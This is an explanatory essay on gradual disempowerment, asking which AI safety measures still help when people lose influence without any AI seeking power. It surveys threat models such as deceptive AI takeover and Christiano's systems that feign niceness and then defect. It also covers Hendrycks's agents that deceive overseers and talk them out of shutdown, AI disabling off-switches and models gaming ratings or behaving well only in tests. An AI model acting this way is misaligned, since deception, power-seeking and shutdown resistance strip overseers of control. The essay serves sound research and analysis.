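# Which AI safety measures fail when people lose influence and no AI intends it

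## What displacement without intent means, and the defences in question

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over work and decisions, without any AI system trying to seize power. Most writing about AI catastrophe instead describes a system with its own aims that deceives its developers, escapes their control and takes over. AI safety researchers developed their main defences against that danger. Researchers have more recently begun to study how far the same defences help when every system follows its orders, and they disagree.

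The problem can arise within a single company. Suppose a maker of kitchen appliances has a department of forty people who buy its steel, motors and shipping. A rival gives the same job to AI agents that compare thousands of suppliers overnight, and cuts its prices by 6 per cent. The appliance maker does the same. Its costs fall, and nobody in the firm has reason to regret the change. It then hands hiring to AI agents too, because the rival now fills posts in days. A few years later, the system that forecasts demand also chooses which products to make and which factories to close, because the directors who used to overrule it were wrong more often than it was. The directors still sign the plan every quarter. The systems answer questions truthfully, spend only what they are authorised to spend, and would stop at once if anyone switched them off.

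Then the appliance maker's board wants to keep open a plant that the system's plan would close. The buyers who knew the suppliers left long ago, and nobody on the staff can draw up a plan that competes with the system's. If the directors insist anyway, costs rise, lenders notice, and orders go to competitors that followed their own systems' advice. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile of the problem by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a similar case in which a board defies its AIs and the share price plummets because the AIs had the better strategy. The appliance maker's board keeps all its legal powers but can't use them to change course without ruining the firm.

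One company in this state is not a catastrophe, because its customers can shop elsewhere, a regulator can step in, and somebody can start another company. The worry is that the suppliers, banks, broadcasters and ministries around it will all make the same bargain.

Parts of the example are already on sale. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than a hundred contributors from 13 countries, describes a sharp rise during 2025 in the deployment of AI agents, which act directly on their surroundings, whereas earlier models only produced text or images. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest* (October 2026) reports that big technology companies release new AI assistants almost daily, and lists Meta's Muse, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's dots among them. A digital assistant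 does far less than a system that sets a manufacturer's strategy. Doubts about reliability and security still hold companies back, as Casper and Mindermann note, but those are the doubts developers are working hardest to remove.

### The terms

Displacement means that AI replaces people in work, decisions and culture, and people lose influence as a result. A dishwasher doesn't count, because it replaces human work without reducing anyone's influence. Replacing the forty people in the purchasing department removes influence because people who know the suppliers can tell the board that it is making a mistake, and they can strike or quit, which gives the board a reason to listen.

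A goal-directed AI chooses actions because they bring about some outcome, whether someone assigned that outcome or the system has come to pursue it on its own. The purchasing agent qualifies, since it picks suppliers in order to lower costs. *The shutdown problem*, a paper on designing agents that people can switch off, explains why goal-direction worries safety researchers. Many different goals give an agent a reason to prevent its own shutdown, because it can better achieve them while it is running. The paper quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A capable agent with such a reason might disable its off-switch, copy itself to new servers or block access to its power supply.

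Those would all be cases of power-seeking, which means acting to gain or keep resources or control that the system's operators did not grant. The appliance maker's systems end up in charge of more money than any human buyer ever handled, but this is not power-seeking, because the directors gave them all of it, each time for reasons they could have defended to shareholders. If the purchasing agent had opened one small hidden account to protect its budget, that would have been power-seeking, even though far less money was involved. So we can't tell whether any machine sought control from the amount of control machines end up with alone.

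A system's abilities don't settle the matter either. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews the main arguments that advanced AI would seek power and explains the role of three properties in them. Autonomy lets a system act without direct human intervention, generality lets it work across many domains, and intelligence lets it pursue its goals effectively. These properties make a system dangerous if its goals are bad, but they are also what the appliance maker was paying for.

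Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off or even grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could end or cripple civilisation, includes a permanent form of this among its endpoints, in which people remain numerous and prosperous but have lost any meaningful influence over where civilisation is going. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure even their basic needs. For example, a pensioner in the relative case lives comfortably on dividends from companies that no person steers. In the absolute case, the dividends stop, and the institutions that could restart them have no reason to do so.

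Not everyone would call the relative case a disaster. 80,000 Hours accepts that some versions could look like a utopia, with people flourishing in a society that benevolent AI systems run for them. It worries that humanity might hand over control unintentionally, in a way few people would endorse. Power concentration is a separate outcome, in which a few people keep their influence and the rest lose it. If the appliance maker's largest shareholder can still save the plant with a phone call, fewer people have influence over the company, but humans still control it.

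Permanence needs separate treatment because people have lost influence before and regained it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses two quantities. The first, $H_{\text{agency}}$, runs from 0, where people have no meaningful agency, to 1, where their influence is strong and effective. The second, $Q_{\text{agency}}$, is low when the estimated conditional probability of permanent loss is high. People are permanently disempowered only if they lose influence and never again have a realistic way to restore it. The appliance maker would score low on $H_{\text{agency}}$ but much higher on $Q_{\text{agency}}$, as long as there are regulators, other firms and people who still know how to buy steel.

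Both quantities are shorthand, and nobody has measured them. According to the analysis, choosing which kinds of influence should count is partly a moral judgement. A single score also doesn't show how influence is distributed. A world where ten people hold all the influence and eight billion have none might get the same score as one where everyone has a little.

### What the standard defences are for

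*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines loss of control broadly enough to include the appliance maker. Under its definition, advanced AI systems operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it, whether people passively cede control or AI systems actively undermine it. In practice, different specialists have often studied these two cases. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, mentions the possibility that AI makes the world too complex for people to understand or shape, and calls it worthy of reflection, but sets it aside to study AI systems that seize power. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment with guidance from nominees of more than 30 countries, class loss of control as a malfunction and treat labour-market effects and risks to human autonomy separately, as systemic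 risks. This division is reasonable enough, but it means that the best-developed defences address loss of control as a malfunction.

An AI is intent-aligned if it tries to do what the person or organisation it works for wants. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave this definition in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). The failure he had in mind was an AI that works at cross purposes to humanity, say because it wants the distant future to contain many paperclips while people want to flourish. The definition concerns motive, not competence, so an assistant that buys apples because it believes its employer likes them is aligned even if the employer would have preferred oranges. Developers try to instil the right motive in training, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes outputs like the better-rated ones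 more common. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* reviews an argument that this method encourages models to game the ratings, form goals that nobody intended and seek power in pursuit of them. Work on intent alignment aims to stop such goals from forming. The appliance maker's systems have no such goals, since they want what the firm wants.

A power-seeking evaluation tests whether a model tries to gain resources, deceive its operators or avoid correction. Evaluators might give a model a long task, let it discover that someone plans to switch it off halfway through, and leave it a way to prevent this. Some evaluations measure capability, such as whether a model can copy itself to another machine. Others measure what *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls propensity, which is how often and why a system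 uses its ability to undermine control. These evaluations are meant to prevent the release of a model that looks obedient but would turn on its operators if it had the chance. Testers therefore worry about models that can tell a test from real use and behave well only in the test. The paper cautions that results so far are evidence about particular component abilities and do not show that current systems could bring about a full loss of control.

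Control measures are meant to limit the harm a disobedient model can do once it is running, in case alignment has failed and testing has missed the failure. They consist of monitoring, containment and shutdown. Casper and Mindermann's research priorities for agents in the economy include sandboxing, which confines an agent to a closed environment to contain its mistakes, and real-time monitoring with the power to intervene while the agent works. Their companion report on agents adds principles such as least privilege, under which an agent gets only the access its task requires, and interruptibility. The appeal of these measures is that they do not depend on the model's good intentions. At the appliance maker, monitoring would turn up nothing to report, and the firm could not afford to use the off-switch even though it would work.

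### The claim and the main objection

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the central claim that society can go wrong even while its AI systems behave. The paper first appeared in January 2025 and then that July at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. In their account, people have explicit influence over large institutions, which they exert on purpose when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also have implicit influence, because institutions that need their labour, taxes and cooperation cannot neglect them altogether. Both weaken as AI replaces human labour and thought. The economy, culture and the state can then drift from what people want even if every system follows its instructions. Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses in one domain would feed losses in the others until the result was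 effectively irreversible.

Their position paper relies on reasoning about how institutions work, not on an experiment in which the whole process has run its course. 80,000 Hours thinks the problem is potentially very important but says it is very uncertain how likely any such scenario is. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, objects that they assume AI advances without interruption while human influence steadily declines. Strikes, bans and elections fought over the issue would interrupt that advance.

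*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, makes the main counter-claim, that if AI systems really are aligned, people will have truthful and extremely capable advisers to warn them that they are losing influence and help them correct this. It also argues that any loss of influence will affect most people but not all, because those who own capital, run the leading AI companies or govern the leading states will keep theirs.

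The two sides disagree about what happens when the appliance maker's largest shareholder asks the planning system whether anyone still controls the firm. Both can assume that the system answers honestly. The notes predict that she, or a handful of people in her position, would then act on the answer, using AI to help them reach an agreement with their competitors. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, she may learn the truth but find that her firm cannot survive if it is the only one to act on it, and that the institutions that might once have forced all firms to act together have also slipped out of human control.

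## Which catastrophes need an AI that seeks power

The directors of the appliance maker lost control of their firm to systems that never tried to take it. We can distinguish cases like theirs from an AI takeover by asking whether the catastrophe would still happen if the AI had no wish for power and everything else stayed the same.

The wish for power has to include wanting power as a means, because hardly anyone who worries about takeover imagines an AI that wants power for its own sake. *Clarifying AI X-risk* (2022), by DeepMind's AGI safety team, describes power-seeking as an instrumental subgoal, which a system pursues because it helps with its other goals. In the altered story, the systems are as capable as before and work as hard at their tasks, but they never seek more power than their operators grant them.

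The best-known takeover story depends on an AI that seeks power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paperclips. As Kasirzadeh (2024) recounts in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the system might kill people so that they can't switch it off, or use their bodies as raw material. If it didn't seek power, it would make paperclips from the wire its owners buy until somebody turned it off. Removing power-seeking doesn't change the appliance maker's story, because its systems never sought power.

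A story passes the test if even a perfect defence against power-seeking AI would not prevent the catastrophe it describes. A story that passes may still be far-fetched.

### Goals without power-seeking

Goal-directed AI and power-seeking AI are separate assumptions, though people often confuse them. The standard argument for AI takeover treats them separately. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, starts from highly capable systems that make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. As Thorstad sets out in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Carlsmith's premises include that such systems will be possible to build, that there will be strong incentives to build them, and that aligned ones will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive. Power-seeking is a further premise, so somebody could accept that capable planners will become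 common and deny that they will seek more power than people give them.

People could easily be displaced in that world. An agent that can run an entire purchasing department replaces more people than a program that drafts their emails, and it can do so while staying within its budget.

AI without goals can also displace people. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, tell a story about an algorithm that only makes predictions. Employers use it to predict whether an applicant is likely to be arrested in the next year. Innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find work, and some of them steal to get by. The police use the same algorithm to choose whom to investigate, so they arrest more of the unemployed, and news of the arrests makes the next round of predictions worse. Critch and Russell claim that all of humanity could lose its standing in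 a similar way. Their example falls well short of that, since the employers and the police are still human and still in charge. But it does show that a ban on goal-directed AI might slow displacement without ruling it out.

### Seven threat models

A deceptive AI that didn't seek power would not take over, and it would have much less reason to deceive anyone. In the version of takeover that DeepMind's team found most plausible, training produces a system that plans towards a goal its designers did not intend. The system seeks power, so it hides its real goal until it is too late to correct. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, writes that a sudden loss of control doesn't require the AI to act intentionally, only to be competent enough to carry out plans that end in catastrophe. The AI indeed need not be malicious, but Chin's account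 still relies on the idea that a superintelligent system would come to seek power whatever its original goal.

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) tells two stories, and the test gives a different result for each. In the first, AI gets much better at pursuing goals people can measure over short periods. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try thousands of messages and keep the ones that work. Nobody can use trial and error in the same way to help Bob work out whether Alice would build the kind of society he wants. As the gap between these two kinds of goals widens, police forces bring down reported crime partly by suppressing complaints. Investors own shares in ever more profitable companies, while their advisers manipulate them into thinking their money has changed something. People do get richer for a while, so they disagree about whether anything is wrong.

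No system in this story has to seek influence. But these systems also differ from the appliance maker's, because they pursue the measure while their users wanted what it was meant to track. Christiano offers both stories as what happens if people fail to solve intent alignment.

Some alignment researchers doubt that the first story is a catastrophe at all unless AI seeks power. If the systems don't resist correction, people who notice the harm can repair it. For example, YouTube's recommendation algorithm originally maximised clicks, and YouTube later changed it to learn from human feedback. Christiano argues that such repairs would become impossible for good because millions of systems pursuing simple goals would end up opposing any large-scale fix. His argument partly supports the doubters, since a system that blocks a fix to protect its score is at least close to seeking power.

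The longer version of the gradual disempowerment paper gives a better reply. Kulveit and colleagues observe that states and economies have turned against people many times, but that they always still relied on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to support basic human needs. YouTube, too, needed human viewers when it changed its algorithm. If institutions stop needing people, past repairs are weak evidence about the future. So the first story passes the test, but something other than the bad measures has to make the outcome permanent.

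In Christiano's second story, the systems do want influence. Training searches through many possible ways of behaving, and a system that wants influence will score well because that is how it gets deployed. If developers favour systems that seem nice, they teach influence-seekers to seem nice. These systems make themselves useful until society could no longer recover if many of them failed at once. They then stop cooperating when a war or a serious cyberattack comes.

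Without influence-seeking, such a shock could still make many brittle machines fail at once, and Christiano grants that the immediate damage might look much the same. But people could clean up afterwards, which they can't do in the original scenario because the influence-seeking systems are still there and are too sophisticated to get rid of.

Misuse and AI-enabled coups don't need an AI that seeks power, because the people using the AI already do. A general could seize the capital with drones that only follow orders. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts stories in which nearly everyone dies according to who, if anyone, intended to kill. In one story, robotics companies are at war with their own governments, and one company vaccinates its staff, releases a pathogen and tries to use the vaccine as a bargaining chip.

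To separate such cases from displacement, we also have to remove the human intention to do harm or seize power. The coup and the pathogen then disappear, but displacement remains. Mixed cases disappear only if we remove both this intention and the AI's pursuit of power. In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposes treating people and AIs who try to grab power illegitimately as a single "misaligned coalition".

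Kasirzadeh contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable decline. The decisive hypothesis is that an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, causes it. The accumulative hypothesis is that smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until a trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have wrecked public debate, and surveillance is everywhere. Then a cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, governments can't coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

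The scenario doesn't require an AI that seeks power, but it does require malicious people to spread the disinformation and, most likely, to launch the attack. The hypothesis is broader, because the trigger could be a solar storm instead of an attack.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread everywhere, but societies recovered from it, so it is poor evidence that the damage would be permanent. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis also differs from displacement because it ends with institutions breaking down. The appliance maker's institutions work better than ever, but no longer for the people who used to run them.

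Gradual disempowerment doesn't require an AI that seeks power. Kulveit and colleagues designed the scenario to occur "without any coordinated power-seeking". The word "coordinated" leaves room for some systems to seek power on their own, but the argument doesn't need them to.

Critch and Tsimerman describe a deadly version of this kind of story, in which robots become legal persons, win elections, and come to do most of the world's producing and consuming. Solar panels replace crops because they are more profitable, and most of the remaining humans starve. Critch and Tsimerman class these deaths as unintentional. That fits poorly with a scene in which machines kill violent protesters as pests, but the crops would disappear even without that scene.

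In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) describes a path from AIs displacing people to AIs taking over. He argues that natural selection applies wherever individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI agents meet all three conditions because companies customise them for different jobs, build new ones from old ones, and copy whatever works.

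In his story, companies first give AI small tasks and check the results. After months without a mistake they stop checking, and later they give it bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Some firms tell their agents never to break the law, but agents told not to get caught do better because they have more options. Over many generations, the agents that spread most are those that deceive people, gather power and persuade their overseers never to switch them off.

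Hendrycks calls such agents selfish, but he uses the word for behaviour that spreads an AI at people's expense, whether or not the AI intends anything. By this standard, an AI that takes over a task and leaves somebody jobless is often behaving selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on his argument, applies the word to AIs that help people build more intelligent but less understandable successors, because this reduces human control. The appliance maker's systems would count as selfish too, although they never sought power. The first half of Hendrycks's story doesn't depend on power-seeking. Without it, companies would still stop checking and hand over the bank accounts, but the agents would never fight to keep them.

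In the table, a catastrophe "needs" something if it would not follow without it.

| Threat model | Needs goal-directed AI? | Needs AI that seeks power? | Needs people who intend harm or a power grab? | What is left without power-seeking AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by a deceptive AI | Yes | Yes | No | Accidents and errors |
| "You get what you measure" | Yes, with measurable targets as goals | No, though some dispute this | No | A slow loss of direction, perhaps reversible |
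| Influence-seeking systems | Yes | Yes | No | A breakdown that people could repair |
| Misuse and AI-enabled coups | No | No | Yes | The whole catastrophe |
| Accumulative risk | No | No | In the 2040 scenario, but not in the general hypothesis | The whole catastrophe |
| Gradual disempowerment | Not strictly, but capable agents make it much more likely | No | No | The whole catastrophe |
| Natural selection among AIs | For the ending | For the ending | No | Displacement |

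### Earlier ways of sorting

In 2019 most analysts divided AI risks into misuse, where people use a system unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that this leaves a great deal out. Their example is the European railways before the First World War, which nobody misused and which ran as designed. Because the timetables interlocked, a country had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and on one disputed reading this helped turn a crisis into a general war.

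Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore added a structural perspective, for situations in which changing one agent's behaviour would barely change the risk. After an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off. One of their examples is labour displacement, which fits well because an appliance maker that keeps its purchasing staff loses customers to competitors that don't.

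Their thought experiment resembles the removal test, but it changes one agent at a time rather than every AI at once. The difference matters when many systems seek power. If developers fix one of Christiano's influence-seekers, another can take its place, so the risk looks structural even though fixing all of them would remove the risk. The structural perspective also covers much more than displacement. Zwetsloot and Dafoe discuss the possibility that AI could help a state locate its rivals' hidden nuclear missiles, which would put pressure on everyone to strike first and could end in catastrophe without AI replacing anybody.

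A later post, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, warns against treating structural risk as a third category separate from accidents and misuse, because incentives contribute to those too. For example, the Uber self-driving car that killed someone in 2018 had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. The post still counts Christiano's first story among the risks that require neither malice nor incompetence.

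A comment under the post suggests a finer scale from law, which runs from intent through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to pure accident. The scale is useful here because people can sometimes foresee a harm that no AI intends. The appliance maker's directors knew that the buyers would leave, so losing the buyers' expertise was a known side effect. Hardly any of the directors could have foreseen what would happen once every other firm did the same.

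Critch and Russell's taxonomy sorts harms by accountability: whether a single group created the technology, and whether that group expected a major impact, anticipated harm, intended harm, or was acting for a state. Displacement mostly falls under "diffusion of responsibility", where no one group is accountable. They also put a web of automated companies that trade with one another and no longer need people in this category. If a single firm sold all the AI and knew the effects on society, the same displacement would count as willful indifference. A deceptive takeover could also fall into several categories, depending on what the AI's developer expected. The taxonomy is useful for deciding whom a regulator should pursue, but it doesn't separate AI that seeks power from AI that follows instructions, because all the questions about intention concern the creators.

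Chin codes six catastrophic risks along seven dimensions, including intent, the entity responsible and the number of agents. There is no separate dimension for power-seeking. Sudden loss of control involves a single AI and a direct path to harm, with variable intent. Gradual loss of control is unintentional and comes from many interacting agents, and either humans or AIs may be responsible. Some of the coding is shaky. Chin rates the competence behind gradual loss of control as variable in the discussion but as "competent" in the summary, and acknowledges that the choice of dimensions is subjective.

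In Chin's comparison, a developer might prevent a sudden loss of control by not building the dangerous system. The hazard in the gradual case is AI that is good at many tasks. Most people want such AI, so Chin expects most of the work to come later, in managing how society uses it.

Chin cites the flash crash of May 2010, as do Critch and Russell. Trading algorithms from many firms helped cut the value of American shares by about a trillion dollars within minutes, though no algorithm was seeking power. The crash shows that harm can arise without intent, but because prices rebounded within half an hour, it provides little evidence about whether people could lose influence permanently.

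The scheme closest to the removal test comes from DeepMind's team, which sorted published threat models by their path to catastrophe. One path is a misaligned system that seeks power, and the other is complicated interactions between systems that people depend on heavily and can't easily stop. The team focused on technical causes rather than poor human decisions about how to use AI. It described the first path in detail but admitted that it had not analysed the second very much, and it marked parts of the second with question marks.

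### When one world contains both

More than one of the catastrophes in the table may happen, because competition can drive displacement and also make a deliberate takeover more likely. The pressure that led Uber's engineers to switch off a brake could lead an AI developer to skip a safety test. If a company has handed its accounts and hiring to AI systems, any of them that seeks power starts from a much better position.

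Critch, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, compares competition to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If someone distracts one walker, even the one in front, the others carry on and the straggler catches up. Critch argues that the pressure to produce more can likewise exclude people whichever company or AI takes each step, so aligning or shutting down one system may not be enough. He recommends easing the competition and giving AI systems strong preferences against pushing humans aside. Easing the competition should help against both dangers.

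A single event can also involve both dangers. On AXRP, Christiano imagined people trying to take back work they had delegated to 100 billion AI employees. First, they would have no other way to get the work done. Second, the AIs would by then be doing almost everything in the world, and they wouldn't want the change and could stop it. Only the first obstacle would remain under the removal test.

One commenter on *What failure looks like* thinks that such in-between states wouldn't last. If AI is fairly well aligned, people will use it to improve alignment further and undo the damage, and if they can no longer undo it, they will go on to lose nearly everything. The commenter may be right, but people in an in-between state would first have to work out whether they were recovering or losing more control. Suppose the appliance maker's board uses its planning system to decide whether to bring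 back the human buyers. An honest system and one that aims to keep its position would both recommend against it, on the grounds that the firm would lose money. The figures may be correct in both cases, but nobody left at the firm can check them.

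## How ordinary incentives can remove people from the economy, the state and culture

The appliance maker's board lost control after a rival cut its prices by 6 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues claim that equally ordinary pressures could remove people from whole economies, governments and cultures. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and other large institutions broadly serve people's interests today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
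2. People keep them that way through their explicit influence, as when they vote, and their implicit influence, which comes from being needed.
3. If AI takes over people's work and thought, they lose some of both kinds of influence, and the institutions may drift away from what people want.
4. Institutions already reward some behaviour that harms people. AI may be better than humans at earning those rewards, and so do more of the harm.
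5. The institutions depend on one another, so a failure in one makes failures in the others worse.
6. If they all drift together, people end up unable to command resources or affect what happens, and in the worst case unable to keep themselves alive.

The argument depends mostly on implicit influence. A baker who has never voted or gone on strike still has this influence, because a town that lets its bakers starve will have no bread. We rarely notice it because no large society has ever been without it, which also makes the argument hard to test.

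The fourth step is easier to observe. Suppose a lender makes most of its money from customers who misunderstand their loans. Some of its human staff will feel bad about this and explain the terms properly. The lender will earn more with an AI system that does exactly what the lender wants, because the system won't explain the terms properly.

### The economy

In the United States, workers receive about 60 per cent of GDP as pay and benefits, a proportion economists call the labour share. Household spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP. The figures overlap because the first counts money when people earn it and the second counts it when they spend it. Working and spending both give people influence over companies, which must offer conditions that workers will accept and make things that households will buy. If the labour share fell to 10 per cent and people had no other income, such as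 dividends, far fewer companies would make things for ordinary households.

Kulveit and colleagues identify four pressures on companies to adopt AI. The appliance maker was responding to one of them, competition. The other three would have made its choice easier even if its rival had been less aggressive.

AI is easier to scale up than a human workforce. A firm needs years to train another good steel buyer, but it can run another copy of an AI purchasing agent as soon as it has the computing power.

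Gaps in regulation can also give firms a reason to replace people with AI. A firm that employs a person typically has to pay payroll taxes, limit working hours and follow rules about dismissal. Few comparable rules apply to AI agents, and legislators need years to write new ones.

Lastly, people invest less in human skills they expect AI to replace. The firm stops taking trainees because AI may do the job by the time they are good at it, and students avoid the profession for the same reason. Ten years later the firm can't find good human buyers, even if the AI turned out worse than expected. Similarly, David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, said in an interview with Rob Wiblin (2025) that he expects investors to stop funding universities and other forms of "human capital" once automation pays better.

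People may lose influence while they still have jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that workers will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. Such teams might win because they are faster, even if their work reflects human values less well than work done by people alone. Employment could therefore stay high long after people begin to lose influence.

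Economists would object by citing the principle of comparative advantage. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because her time is worth more in court. Similarly, people could go on doing the work where AI's advantage over them is smallest. Duvenaud accepts that this suggests humans will always have some job, but he thinks that slow and unreliable people may cost more to deal with than their work is worth. That seems likely in a supply chain where contracts are renegotiated overnight, and less likely in a nursery or a theatre, where customers may want a human. The principle also doesn't determine how much the remaining jobs will pay.

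### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch described where these pressures could ultimately lead. In his scenario, companies start selling software that studies a firm's accounts, messages and office politics and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers buy it and find that it can manage their staff directly. Firms that don't use it fall behind.

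The most automated firms close deals fastest, so they increasingly trade with one another. They include builders, utilities, materials suppliers and factories whose robots can make almost anything. Critch calls this network the production web. One member develops software that can do engineering work, including upgrading the management software. Within a few years, most of these companies have replaced all their human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

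The network now needs no human suppliers, but it still sells people many cheap goods. Then the companies decide that human-run banks are too slow and switch to digital currencies, so regulators lose the transaction records. Board members can't tell whether their own companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". Nobody can win a case against the companies, because competition cases depend on showing harm to consumers, and consumers are doing very well.

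By the time everyone agrees that the companies are working against humanity's long-term interests, people depend on them for basic needs and can't stop them. The companies no longer need to please human customers. They use up resources that people need but machines don't: farmland, drinking water and finally oxygen.

Critch then changes the details, but every version ends the same way. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate and keep up, and regulators demand detailed reports on what the companies are doing. But some countries adopt looser rules, the companies move there, and those economies boom. Stricter countries relax their own rules or become less important.

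This is what Critch means by a robust agent-agnostic process. It is robust because it carries on when somebody drops out, and agent-agnostic because it doesn't matter who takes which step. A feedback loop keeps it going, because slower producers lose business to faster ones. In Critch's military example, two countries each threaten to annihilate the other if it attacks, and one country's detection system raises a false alarm. Everyone dies whether the system fires automatically or a human crew follows orders to fire when the system reports an attack.

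Changing the whole process may therefore be easier than changing one participant. Critch compares such a process to a group of people walking to a restaurant, where it might be easier to persuade the whole group not to go than to persuade one person. Not all such processes are harmful, and he endorses a proposal to have regulators compete to find better ways of controlling AI.

The versions all end the same way because Critch wrote them that way. The pressures that the appliance maker faced are enough to explain the early steps, but not the ending. A company seeking only profit would have no reason to strip farmland once its customers were gone, unless other machines were paying for the result. Critch therefore gives the companies objectives that nobody chose. Training happened to instil these objectives, which roughly amount to maximising production. He also describes the companies' facilities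 as "well-defended". If the AI systems built those defences to keep their owners out, they were seeking power.

The version with the automated banks largely avoids this second problem. In that version, governments can't shut the network down without a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on those companies to survive. That dependence alone could keep the network running, even if every machine in it would obey an order to stop.

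### The state

Governments need people as well. Most rich countries raise much of their revenue by taxing wages and what workers buy, so a government that ruined its workers would soon lose much of its income. Duvenaud thinks this dependence explains the rise of democracy. In his account, countries that gave ordinary people schooling and a say in government fought better and produced more, which put pressure on other countries to do the same. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he says. If a state got most of its revenue from a few companies with large data centres, it would have less reason to pay for schools.

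Rulers have also needed soldiers and police, who sometimes refuse to obey. In Petrograd in 1917, soldiers ordered to fire on demonstrators joined them instead, and the tsar abdicated within days. A government with armed drones and automated surveillance would have much less to fear from its own troops.

People could lose control of the law less noticeably. Politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing ones mean. Duvenaud expects this to improve government at first, since politicians with better advice can represent their voters better. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* goes further and argues that it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to AI systems that are aligned and more competent than we are. But judges and voters can't check a law on their own if they need the system that drafted it to explain it.

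*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how a government could lose the human capacity to check decisions. Officials bypass human deliberation because it is slow, so they get less practice at it. The analysts who could have spotted long-term problems leave or spend their time on emergencies. Elections still take place, and representatives still approve budgets. In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years if people have formal ways to contest AI decisions. These figures come from a model of a government that doesn't exist yet, so they illustrate the mechanism but are weak evidence of when it might happen.

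Rentier states are the best historical comparison. They live largely on income from oil or another resource and depend much less on taxing their people's work. A reader's comment under Jan Kulveit's post *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025) explains that a ruler who needs skilled workers to generate tax revenue will pay for schools and roads, but a ruler with gold deposits near a port doesn't have to. The Gulf monarchies fit this pattern in one respect, since their governments have plenty of oil money and give their citizens little say.

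Saudi Arabia and Oman are rentier states, but they are also high-income countries where the state gives citizens free healthcare and employs many of them. Their citizens are closer to relative disempowerment than to absolute disempowerment. Rentier states therefore do not show that people become poor when the state stops needing their labour. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which argues for a tax on AI, is wrong to group these two countries with Venezuela as rentier states where most citizens live in abject poverty.

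Even the political lesson has exceptions, such as Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Institutions built while the state needs its people can therefore survive a change in where its money comes from. Many oil states were already autocracies before they had oil, and political scientists disagree about how much difference the oil made. But the comparison could also understate the danger, because every rentier state so far has needed human soldiers, police and officials, and AI might replace them too.

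The same commenter mentions Belarus, where the government ignored enormous protests after a disputed election. Belarus shows that a ruler with loyal security forces can sometimes defy people even when the country needs their labour. It is a poor example of a state that doesn't need its workers, because its economy relies on large state-owned factories.

Another reader asks why modern economies support so many people who contribute nothing to them, if being useful matters so much. Part of the answer, as a third reader points out, is that workers care about their relatives. Many of those who don't work can also vote. A pensioner can therefore be quite safe without being useful, as long as she has useful people on her side, but she would be less safe if her children weren't useful either.

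### Culture

Ideas can spread without being good for anyone, but until now they have needed living people to spread them. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade sex, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have almost none today. A movement that persuaded everybody to stop working would run out of food. In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo (2026) calls this dependence on people a weak but real guardrail. It is certainly weak, since foot-binding and duelling lasted for centuries without destroying the societies that practised them.

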